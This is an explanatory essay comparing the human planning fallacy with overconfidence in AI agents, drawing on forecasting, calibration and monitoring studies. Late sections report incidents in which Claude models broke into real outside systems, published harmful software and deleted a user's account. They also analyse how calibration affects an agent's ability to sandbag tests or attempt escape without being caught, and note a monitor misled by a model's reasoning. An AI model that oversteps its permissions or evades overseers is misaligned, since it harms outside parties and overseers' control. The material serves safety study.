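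Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, and also predicted the date if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
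|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. More than half missed even the date they had predicted for the worst case.

Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Like Forecaster B in the invented example, the students were too optimistic but ranked the cases well.

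The result was similar for ordinary tasks. Buehler and colleagues asked students to name one piece of schoolwork and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, they meant to finish within a week. The students expected the schoolwork to take 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They expected the other tasks to take 5.0 days, but those took 9.2. On average, the students were 74 per cent sure of finishing the schoolwork on time, but only 37 per cent of them did. In a 1995 study by the same psychologists, students named dates by which they were 99 per cent sure of finishing a project, and 45 per cent finished by then.

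### Inside and outside views

Someone estimating how long it takes to reach the station can add up a five-minute wait and a 25-minute ride, or can check how long the last twenty trips took. The first method is the inside view, which uses the details of the case at hand, and the second is the outside view, which uses the record of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on the inside view even when they have a record to consult, and that this causes the planning fallacy.

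Completion dates forecast from the inside view tend to be too early because many small risks of delay add up, as in the earlier example of a 20-step plan. People who know this often add slack, but usually too little. The outside view avoids the problem because the forecaster doesn't have to work out what will go wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky also suggested that the wording of a question can change which view people take. An expert who is asked what a new product will cost to develop is likely to add up the costs of its parts. If the question is instead by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget, the expert is more likely to think of how far other projects went over budget. Their procedure for using records of other projects led to what is now called reference class forecasting.

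Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project, to see which view people take. In the 67 usable recordings, an average of 71 per cent of each student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, and 3 per cent were about possible problems. Only 7 per cent were about the student's own past projects, and most of those were about projects that had gone well.

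Another experiment tested whether reminding people when they usually finish assignments improves their forecasts. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Before forecasting, one group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A second group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed that pattern, and described how that could plausibly happen. A third group made their forecasts without a reminder.

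| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Recalling the past made no significant difference on its own. Applying it to the tutorial removed the bias, but the forecasts were no more accurate. They missed the actual date by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days without a reminder, because some students now predicted that they would finish later than they did.

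The students' past record would have been a poor guide here. They said they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline, which would have meant finishing the tutorial on about day nine on average, but they finished on about day seven. An outside view can therefore also be wrong if the new task differs from the old ones in a relevant way.

### Wishes, memory and excuses

Wishful thinking is a rival explanation. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model implies that paying people for accurate forecasts reduces the bias and paying them to finish quickly increases it. Earlier experiments found both effects.

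Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishes sometimes play a part, but pointed out that people often underestimate times and costs even when they are penalised for it. In Buehler and colleagues' study of everyday tasks, the half of the students who knew that the researchers would check their forecasts were just as optimistic as the rest. This is evidence against the students only wanting to make a good impression. It is weaker evidence against the influence of private wishes, which a student might have whether or not anyone checks.

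In 2005 Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed that people underestimate how long a task will take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, looking back at past tasks will not correct the forecast. This can't easily explain the tutorial experiment, where the students remembered finishing close to their deadlines and still predicted an earlier date. The work also took only about an hour, so they must have finished later than predicted mostly because they started late.

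People may also know their record but decide that it doesn't apply. A student who blames last month's late essay on a visit from relatives, for example, has no reason to expect the next one to be late. After the tutorial, students who had finished later than predicted rated their reasons as more temporary (4.5 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to that kind of assignment than students who had finished on time did. In the think-aloud study, students gave more temporary causes for their own past lateness than for a friend's.

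### Coding agents asked about their chances

Language-model agents also overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. A solution changed 107 lines in four files on average. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read and search the code but not run or change it.

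The forecasting agent had only the task and the existing code when it made a forecast before the work. For forecasts after the work, it also had the finished changes, and one variant of this condition added an instruction to look for bugs before giving a forecast. The table shows the average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
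|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average forecast was at least 20 points too high. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70 per cent or higher, but only 11 per cent of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30 per cent.

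Seeing the finished work didn't help the agents tell good attempts from bad ones. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, although with 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the forecaster. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first forecast a 45 per cent chance of success because it doubted that a programmer could find the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After seeing a neat set of changes, it raised the forecast to 82 per cent, but the attempt failed. Koehler's account of explanation would predict this if agents judge whether code is correct by first supposing that it is.

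The researchers also asked for forecasts partway through each attempt, based on the steps taken so far.

| Model | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's forecasts dropped slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it didn't (38 points). An overseer who stopped attempts when confidence fell would therefore have stopped some that would have succeeded as well as some that would have failed. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but it solved only 22 tasks, too few for a precise estimate.

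The forecasts may have fallen and then jumped at the end because the agent mistook unfinished code, which doesn't yet solve the problem, for a failing attempt. The prompt for these forecasts also told the agent to consider signs of confusion, which could have encouraged doubt regardless of how the attempt looked.

### What looking for bugs changed

The prompt to look for bugs lowered all three models' forecasts. As with the repaired world models, lower forecasts alone don't show better judgement, so Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop for successful attempts with the drop for failed ones.

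GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. The prompt made the model more cautious but no better at spotting failures, and a simple statistical rescaling of its original forecasts gave better calibration. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These two models seem to have found some real faults, although the difference between successes and failures was not statistically significant for either model.

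Looking for bugs can help a reviewer forecast success, as in one task that required a program to include a new identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the change to be a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The reviewer that was looking for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave it 25 per cent. The attempt failed. The extra checking raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

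The prompt also changed how often the models agreed. When they forecast before starting work, all three put the chance of success on the same side of 50 per cent for 87 per cent of tasks, and they were right on only 13 per cent of those. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks and were right on 38 per cent of those.

### One-dollar contracts

Overconfidence does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether language models do so by offering them contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. Each model saw 512 different sequences of nine contracts and stated its chance of success before each decision.

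If the chance of success is *p*, the average gain from accepting a contract, in dollars, is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If a model estimates its chance of success at 80 per cent, its expected gain from a contract is 60 cents. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

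The models' choices closely matched their stated chances of success. Each model accepted contracts above a threshold probability, which depended on how much it had earned so far, and declined the rest. The thresholds implied that the models were risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the choices were approximately rational and that the poor results came from inflated probabilities. However, each model gave its probability and decision in a single short reply, so it may have chosen the probability to fit a decision it was already going to make.

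After each accepted contract, the model received feedback on whether its program had worked, with instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Eight contracts provide fairly strong evidence, since a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would fail four or more of them only about 6 per cent of the time. Yet every model's average forecast was still above 50 per cent at the ninth contract.

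The models responded differently to the evidence. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Opus 4, a larger Claude model, did worse than all the Sonnet models.

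Accepting fewer contracts at random wouldn't have raised profits, because half of any random selection would still fail. The models whose profits rose must have declined mostly contracts they would have failed, and they could do this without getting much better at discrimination. Suppose a model gives a 95 per cent chance of success to every task it can do and 85 per cent to every task it can't. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it accepts everything and breaks even. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it accepts only the tasks it can do. Raising the threshold improves its decisions without making its forecasts any less inflated.

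The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may learn faster.

### Estimating running time

People tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take, which is called the planning fallacy, but AI agents often overestimate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks ranged from exam questions to software projects and research. In separate runs, the agents did the same tasks without a time limit.

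| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

The last column counts errors in both directions, so if a task takes 10 minutes, forecasts of 5 and 20 minutes are both wrong by a factor of two. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the real running times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones. Sol's main error was consistently overestimating by a factor of about three.

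Some older and smaller models overestimated how long tasks would take, while others underestimated it. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, most of which took seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the real duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B. OLMo slightly overestimated trivial tasks, but its forecasts for very hard ones were 0.39 times the real duration. Underestimating hard tasks looks more like the human error, but OLMo's forecasts barely correlated with the real times.

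Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, but not how fast they themselves run. Their speed depends on the hardware and the network, neither of which is described in the prompt, so a model may judge a task's duration by how difficult it sounds. In eleven pairs of tasks where the one labelled harder took less time, GPT-5 picked the longer-running task only twice.

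The agents seem to make some allowance for being faster than people. In an early test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the agent Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human professional would need about four times as long as it would. Its successor's forecasts were still a little too high on average, so the allowance may be too small.

Part of the overestimate may come from agents stopping before they have completed the task. The forecasts are for the time needed to complete it, but the measured times run until the agent stops, whether or not it has succeeded. An agent that wrongly judges the task complete will stop early, making its forecast look too long. The same mistake could then explain why agents overestimate both their running times and their success. Comparing forecasts only with successful runs would show how much early stopping contributes to the overestimated times.

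Estimating how long a finished task took is easier for agents than predicting how long a task will take, but only when they have a record of the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 when it could see its own logs, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and other clues. In Garikaparthi's longer tasks, GPT-4o reported spending 30 seconds on work that had run for ten minutes.

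The planning fallacy therefore doesn't carry over to AI agents, at least when recent agents predict their running time. These tests also largely lack one cause of human lateness. The students took about a week to finish an hour's work, presumably because they had other things to do, whereas the agents started at once and did nothing else.

### Forecasting for someone else

People are less optimistic about other people's work. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues had observers predict when students from the tutorial experiment would finish. The observers expected the students to take longer than they actually took, and relied more on the students' past record than the students had. The researchers expected this because observers have less reason to explain away someone else's lateness, and know too little about that person's week to imagine a detailed plan.

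If the same were true of language models, a second copy of a model should judge the first copy's work more realistically. In Kaddour and colleagues' main experiment, a second copy made the forecasts, and on average they were far too high both before and after the work. On a set of 25 tasks, the average forecasts were too high whether a model was judging its own code or another model's. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own model's code a 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51 per cent, while Gemini gave its own code 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. A model's preference for its own work therefore can't explain its overconfidence.

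Human outsiders aren't always pessimistic, however. In Newby-Clark and colleagues' study, people who read a stranger's optimistic plan for filing a tax return expected a much earlier filing than people who read a pessimistic one. They seem to have based their forecasts on the plan they read. A finished set of code changes may raise forecasts as an optimistic plan does, but this can't explain the high forecasts that the copies made before any changes existed.

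The copies also lacked the past record that helped make Buehler's observers more cautious, since none of the prompts described in the study included the model's success rate on such tasks. A researcher could add that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved 35 of the last 100 and see whether the next forecasts fell. If they did, the copies had been missing information. A copy that acknowledged the figure but still forecast 70 per cent because the task looked straightforward would be making the same mistake as the students.

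An agent watching another work may have more doubts about success than the agent doing the work. Barkan and colleagues also had models forecast their own success after each step of 499 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the separate observers in Kaddour and colleagues' study became less confident. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so the observer's position is only one possible reason for the difference. The observers' doubts also did not help identify the failures.

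### Why experience may not correct the error

Agents that start each task afresh have no record of past tasks to learn from, so many developers now have them write lessons after each task and read them before the next. But each lesson comes from a single outcome, and a good decision can fail by chance.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 256 invented situations in which an agent had to choose between two tools for a routine job, such as exporting sales records. In one situation, the first tool had worked 202 times out of 240 and the second 145 times. If the first tool fails once more, its success rate falls from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent, so it is still clearly the better choice.

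A model read an account of a run in which the better tool failed because of a temporary error, and wrote a lesson based on it. A new session of the same model then saw both tools' full records, the news of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki took the instructions for writing lessons from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system that has one instruction for successes and another for failures. The table shows the average over 11 models.

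| What the model had in memory | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson from a run in which the better tool worked | 0.4% |
| A lesson from the run in which it failed | 11.6% |
| The same, after telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time | 7.5% |
| The same, with one writing instruction for all outcomes and the option of changing nothing | 3.1% |

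The lesson gave the model no new evidence about the tools, yet it raised the share of bad choices from 0.4 to 11.6 per cent. This happened only when the lesson followed news of the failure. When it followed a report that the better tool had worked, the share was 0.2 per cent.

Some of these choices may not have been mistakes. The lesson's effect was 18 percentage points in the half of the situations where a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had developed a lasting fault. It was only 4 points in the other half, where, according to the record, failures were independent, one-off events.

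The results behind the average also varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39 per cent of the time after reading the lesson from the failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Changing the writing instructions helped most of the models that had been misled, but hardly helped Mistral Large 4. The new instructions might also stop a model from learning when a tool really has broken, which the experiment didn't test.

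Lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool had worked by luck, models chose it again 0.4 per cent of the time when given the lesson and 0.3 per cent when given an unrelated fact. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions for writing lessons could explain the difference between successes and failures. The instructions for failures are to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something needs to change. Some of the lessons that misled a model included advice to switch tools if the first one failed during a run, but in the next session the model switched before anything had failed.

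The students made the opposite mistake by treating each of their frequent late finishes as an exception, whereas some of these models treated a real exception as a reason to change. So ignoring failures probably doesn't fully explain why models stay overconfident. A lesson about a tool is also not a lesson about the agent's own ability, so an agent could learn to avoid the tool that failed last time and still give itself a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at the next task.

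In the one-dollar contracts, a model also got no feedback on whether it could have done the tasks it declined. An overconfident model accepts most tasks and so gets feedback on its failures, but a model that has become too cautious gets little evidence that it should try again.

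## What biased simulation can do when an agent acts on its own

### When a wrong forecast changes the decision

Suppose a coding agent has finished a change to a company's software and must decide whether to install it without asking anyone. If the change works, the company gains G, and if it fails, the company loses L. With a chance of success *p*, the average gain from installing it is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

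which is positive only if *p* is greater than L/(G + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the agent should go ahead only if the chance of success is above two thirds.

Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex forecast an average 73 per cent chance of success for its finished work, but succeeded 35 per cent of the time. If a successful change gains 1 and a failed one loses 2, an agent with those figures expects to gain 0.73 − 0.54 = 0.19 by installing a change, but actually loses 1.30 − 0.35 = 0.95 on average. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the loss, with the gain fixed at 1.

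| Loss if the change fails | Chance of success needed | Average gain the agent expects | Real average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.46 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | −0.95 |
| 5 | 83% | −0.62 | −2.90 |

Overconfidence of this size leads to the wrong decision only when the loss is between about 0.5 and 2.7 times the gain. Below that range, installing the change is right anyway, and above it, even the inflated forecast is too low to justify installing it.

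When the possible loss is enormous, though, a tiny error in the estimated chance of success can make a bad action look worthwhile. If success gains 1 unit and failure loses 999, the agent needs a 99.9 per cent chance of success to break even. An agent that believes its chance is 99.95 per cent, when it is really 99.5, expects to gain 0.5 units but loses 4 on average. A planner can easily make an error of that size if its rollouts miss a rare branch.

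The one-dollar contracts of Barkan and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that inflated forecasts cause losses. The models' risk aversion offered some protection in that experiment, because a cautious agent requires a higher chance of success than the formula does. But the formula works only if the agent counts the whole loss, including harm to outsiders. An agent that ignores that harm can forecast its success perfectly and still do something it shouldn't.

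If the company can restore the old software at once, the loss from a failure might be 0.2 instead of 2. The average gain is then 0.35 − 0.13 = 0.22, so the overconfident agent is right to go ahead. An irreversible action lacks this protection. This argument rests on arithmetic, since none of these experiments compared reversible with irreversible actions.

### Plans that people approve

Feedback between steps also limits the damage, as it did for the simulated robots that replanned from new observations. Some agents instead write a complete plan, which a person may approve, and then carry it out.

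In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use such an agent for six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment and a flight booking, in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model. It wrote a numbered plan and turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan and some could correct the actions, but nobody could revise the plan once the agent had started carrying it out.

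Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, about 87 per cent trusted the flawed plans and about the same share trusted the correct ones. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust a better guide to which plans were flawed. He et al. suggest that the clear, logical layout made every plan look plausible, although they didn't test badly laid-out plans.

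When nobody intervened, the flawed plan for the credit card payment still produced the right result 78 per cent of the time. The flawed plan for a currency exchange never did, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Participants who noticed this during execution could not add a step. When people could edit the plan beforehand, 10 to 13 per cent of the exchanges succeeded, but editing also made the correct plans slightly worse on average.

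Of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result. In about half of these failures the agent filled in a wrong detail, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action. At this success rate of 67 per cent, an agent that carried out only top-rated plans would roughly break even if each success gained 1 and each failure lost 2. Current agents probably make fewer of these errors, but that would not mean people have become better at spotting flawed plans, which newer models may make more convincing.

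### Copies that share an error

A company may run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose ten copies each install a change that has a 35 per cent chance of working. On average 6.5 of the changes fail, whether or not the copies make the same mistakes. If the failures are independent, all ten changes fail about 1.3 per cent of the time. If the copies always succeed or fail together, all ten fail 65 per cent of the time. Shared errors therefore make it much more likely that there is no working copy to fall back on.

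Shared errors also make checks less reliable. If three reviewers each miss a bad plan 30 per cent of the time, all three miss it 2.7 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 30 per cent of the time when their errors are identical.

When the errors of N forecasters all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

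independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, across four model families. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by this formula no number of copies would be worth as many as 1.5. Ten copies trading in a market answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

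Using models from different companies reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

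*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because even two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both say 50 per cent every time and make identical errors. Some of the models had probably also seen answers in their training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one expects, since some questions are hard for everyone.

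These studies show that models share errors when they answer questions. This suggests, but does not show, that copies will also misjudge the same plan and act on it together. The closest evidence is that Kaddour's three models mostly agreed in their forecasts before starting work, and were usually wrong when they agreed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

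### World models that test the policies they trained

Engineers may want to use a world model to check a policy before releasing it, because testing on real robots is slow and can break things. If the policy also trained inside that model, the test can repeat the errors the policy learned from. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, for example, would have passed a test in the imitation fireball game, but its trick failed in the real game. Even a policy that trained elsewhere could pass too easily if the world model is strongly biased toward predicting success.

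We don't know how often this would happen in practice, but language models that grade other models offer a partial analogy. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers were wrong. A world model that shares a policy's errors would overrate that policy for the same reason.

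### Real systems taken for an exercise

Agents have already done harm after misjudging their situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into outside systems. Each model was doing an exercise against a fictional target and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

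In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, the copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

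Researchers paused a replay and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that the target was real. It answered 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was continuing. By the threshold formula, a 5 per cent chance of real harm justifies stopping if the harm would be more than 19 times the gain. A model that treats its surroundings as staged can ignore that harm altogether.

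Mythos 5 misjudged the situation it was in, which resembles a planning bias but differs from mispredicting the results of an action. It could have correctly predicted that other systems would install the software and still been wrong about whether those systems belonged to anyone. Its instructions also gave it some reason for its initial belief. Anthropic suggests that training in many simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming that they are in one. Like a success prior, that assumption would be a default learned from training data, but it would concern the present situation instead of the outcome.

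The mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the actions either. When the researchers added evidence at one decision point that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time. The model seems to have carried on partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed.

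The other incidents had different causes. An internal research model stopped in every replay when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, so its belief about the target did affect its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that it had permission. It deleted a user's account, possibly permanently. Further evidence that the company was real didn't change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut its rate of action against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent.

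Biased reasoning can mislead an overseer as well as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it couldn't.

In a staged version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent. The two newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the situation was staged, so it is hard to predict from these figures how they would behave in a real one.

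### How overconfidence can limit harm

Poor self-knowledge can also hinder an agent that wants to deceive its overseers, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test to hide its abilities. Suppose it aims for 50 correct answers out of 100. It answers the 50 questions it feels sure of and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If only 70 per cent of those 50 answers are right, it scores 35. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would miss their target by enough for overseers to notice, though they measured the models' forecasts and did not test deliberate underperformance.

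They make a similar argument about attempts to escape oversight, where a failure can expose the agent. But an overconfident agent also makes more attempts. Suppose two agents, one well calibrated and one overconfident, act only if they believe their chance of success is above 80 per cent, and the real chance is 30 per cent. The well-calibrated agent would not try, but the overconfident one might. It would succeed three times in ten, and overseers would catch it the other seven. The well-calibrated agent could be more dangerous later if it waits for an opportunity with a real 95 per cent chance of success. Which agent does more harm depends on how often such opportunities arise and how overseers respond to a failed attempt.

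This protection may not last, because several models became more selective after a few contracts, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly. Training an agent to recognise tasks it will fail makes it safer in ordinary use, but the same skill would help a misaligned agent, or a criminal using an agent, avoid attempts that would fail and expose them.

### The cost of caution

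An agent can also be too pessimistic. A model that declined every one-dollar contract would have done no better than one that accepted them all. If success gains 1 and failure loses 2, an agent that has an 80 per cent chance of success but believes it has 60 per cent will decline, giving up an average gain of 0.40.

Anthropic had to weigh such drawbacks when it trained Mythos 5. It had built training tasks that could not be completed legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the released version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees also found that version more usable, but it had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. After later experiments, Anthropic doubted that the tasks contributed much to laziness. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more biased reasoning, a version trained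 with a wider set of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

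## Checking predictions against outcomes

An overseer can't tell from one result whether an agent is too optimistic or too cautious, since even a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success fails one time in ten. To judge that, the overseer needs to compare many forecasts with their outcomes.

### Keeping a prediction log

Comparing predictions with outcomes requires a log with one entry for each decision. Before the agent acts, the overseer's software records the task, the plan, the forecast and the test for whether the plan succeeded. It adds the result afterwards. The order matters because a forecast made after the first few actions already includes information from their results, and someone who defines success afterwards can adjust the definition to match the result.

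In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) collected such a record for three language models that work through a computer's command line. They gave each model only the description of a task, asked it five times to estimate its chance of success, and averaged the answers. The model made up to 32 attempts at the task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and the task's own grading program judged the results. Attempts that ended in an error counted as failures. Leaving them out would have made the models look less overconfident than they were.

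An agent shouldn't judge its own success. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. One model's record of forecasts and outcomes also doesn't apply to another model. On a different task, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

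### The mean gap and the Brier score

Let pᵢ be the forecast for plan *i*, and let yᵢ be 1 if the plan succeeded and 0 if it failed. For *n* plans,

mean gap = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A positive gap means the forecasts were too optimistic on average. Forecasts that are too high and too low cancel out in the gap but not in the Brier score. The Brier score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (always certain and always wrong), and a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

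The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. Of the three invented forecasters in the first section, A scores 0.24, B 0.29 and C 0.19. B ranks the plans perfectly but scores worst because its forecasts for the failures are so high.

The table gives Suvarna and colleagues' results on 100 tasks. The last column is r × (1 − r), the score of a forecaster that predicts the model's overall success rate, *r*, for every task.

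| Model | Success rate | Mean gap | Brier score | Score for always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

All three models would have scored better by forecasting their own average success rate for every task, though that rate could come only from a record of their results. On a second set of 89 harder tasks, their forecasts fell by less than their success rates, and the gaps between the two grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

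An audit of 100 tasks leaves a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of the mean gap is s/√n, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences pᵢ − yᵢ. With one attempt per task and a success rate near one half, *s* is about 0.5, so the standard error is

0.5 / √100 = 0.05

and the 95 per cent interval extends about 10 points either side of the measured gap. A measured gap of 13 points could then be a true gap of 3 or of 23. Halving the interval takes about 400 tasks. Repeated attempts at the same tasks help less, because they give no information about other tasks. Suvarna and colleagues therefore estimated their uncertainty by redrawing whole tasks at random from their results, 1,000 times, and recalculating the gap each time.

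### Separating selection from other optimism

A log from ordinary use contains only the plans that the agent chose. The gap between their forecasts and their outcomes reflects both the model's optimism about plans in general and the selection effect, which is the extra optimism that comes from picking the plan with the highest forecast. To separate the two, an overseer can also run plans chosen without regard to their forecasts.

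Since some of those plans will be bad, this needs a safe test environment, such as a simulator or an isolated copy of the software. For each task, the planner lists its candidates and forecasts the chance of success for every one. The overseer runs the chosen plan, resets the environment and runs a plan drawn at random from the same list. Suppose the results are:

| Plans | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap |
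|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Drawn at random | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The model overrates an ordinary candidate by 8 points, so the other 12 points come from selection. The planner is still useful because its chosen plans succeed more often than the random ones.

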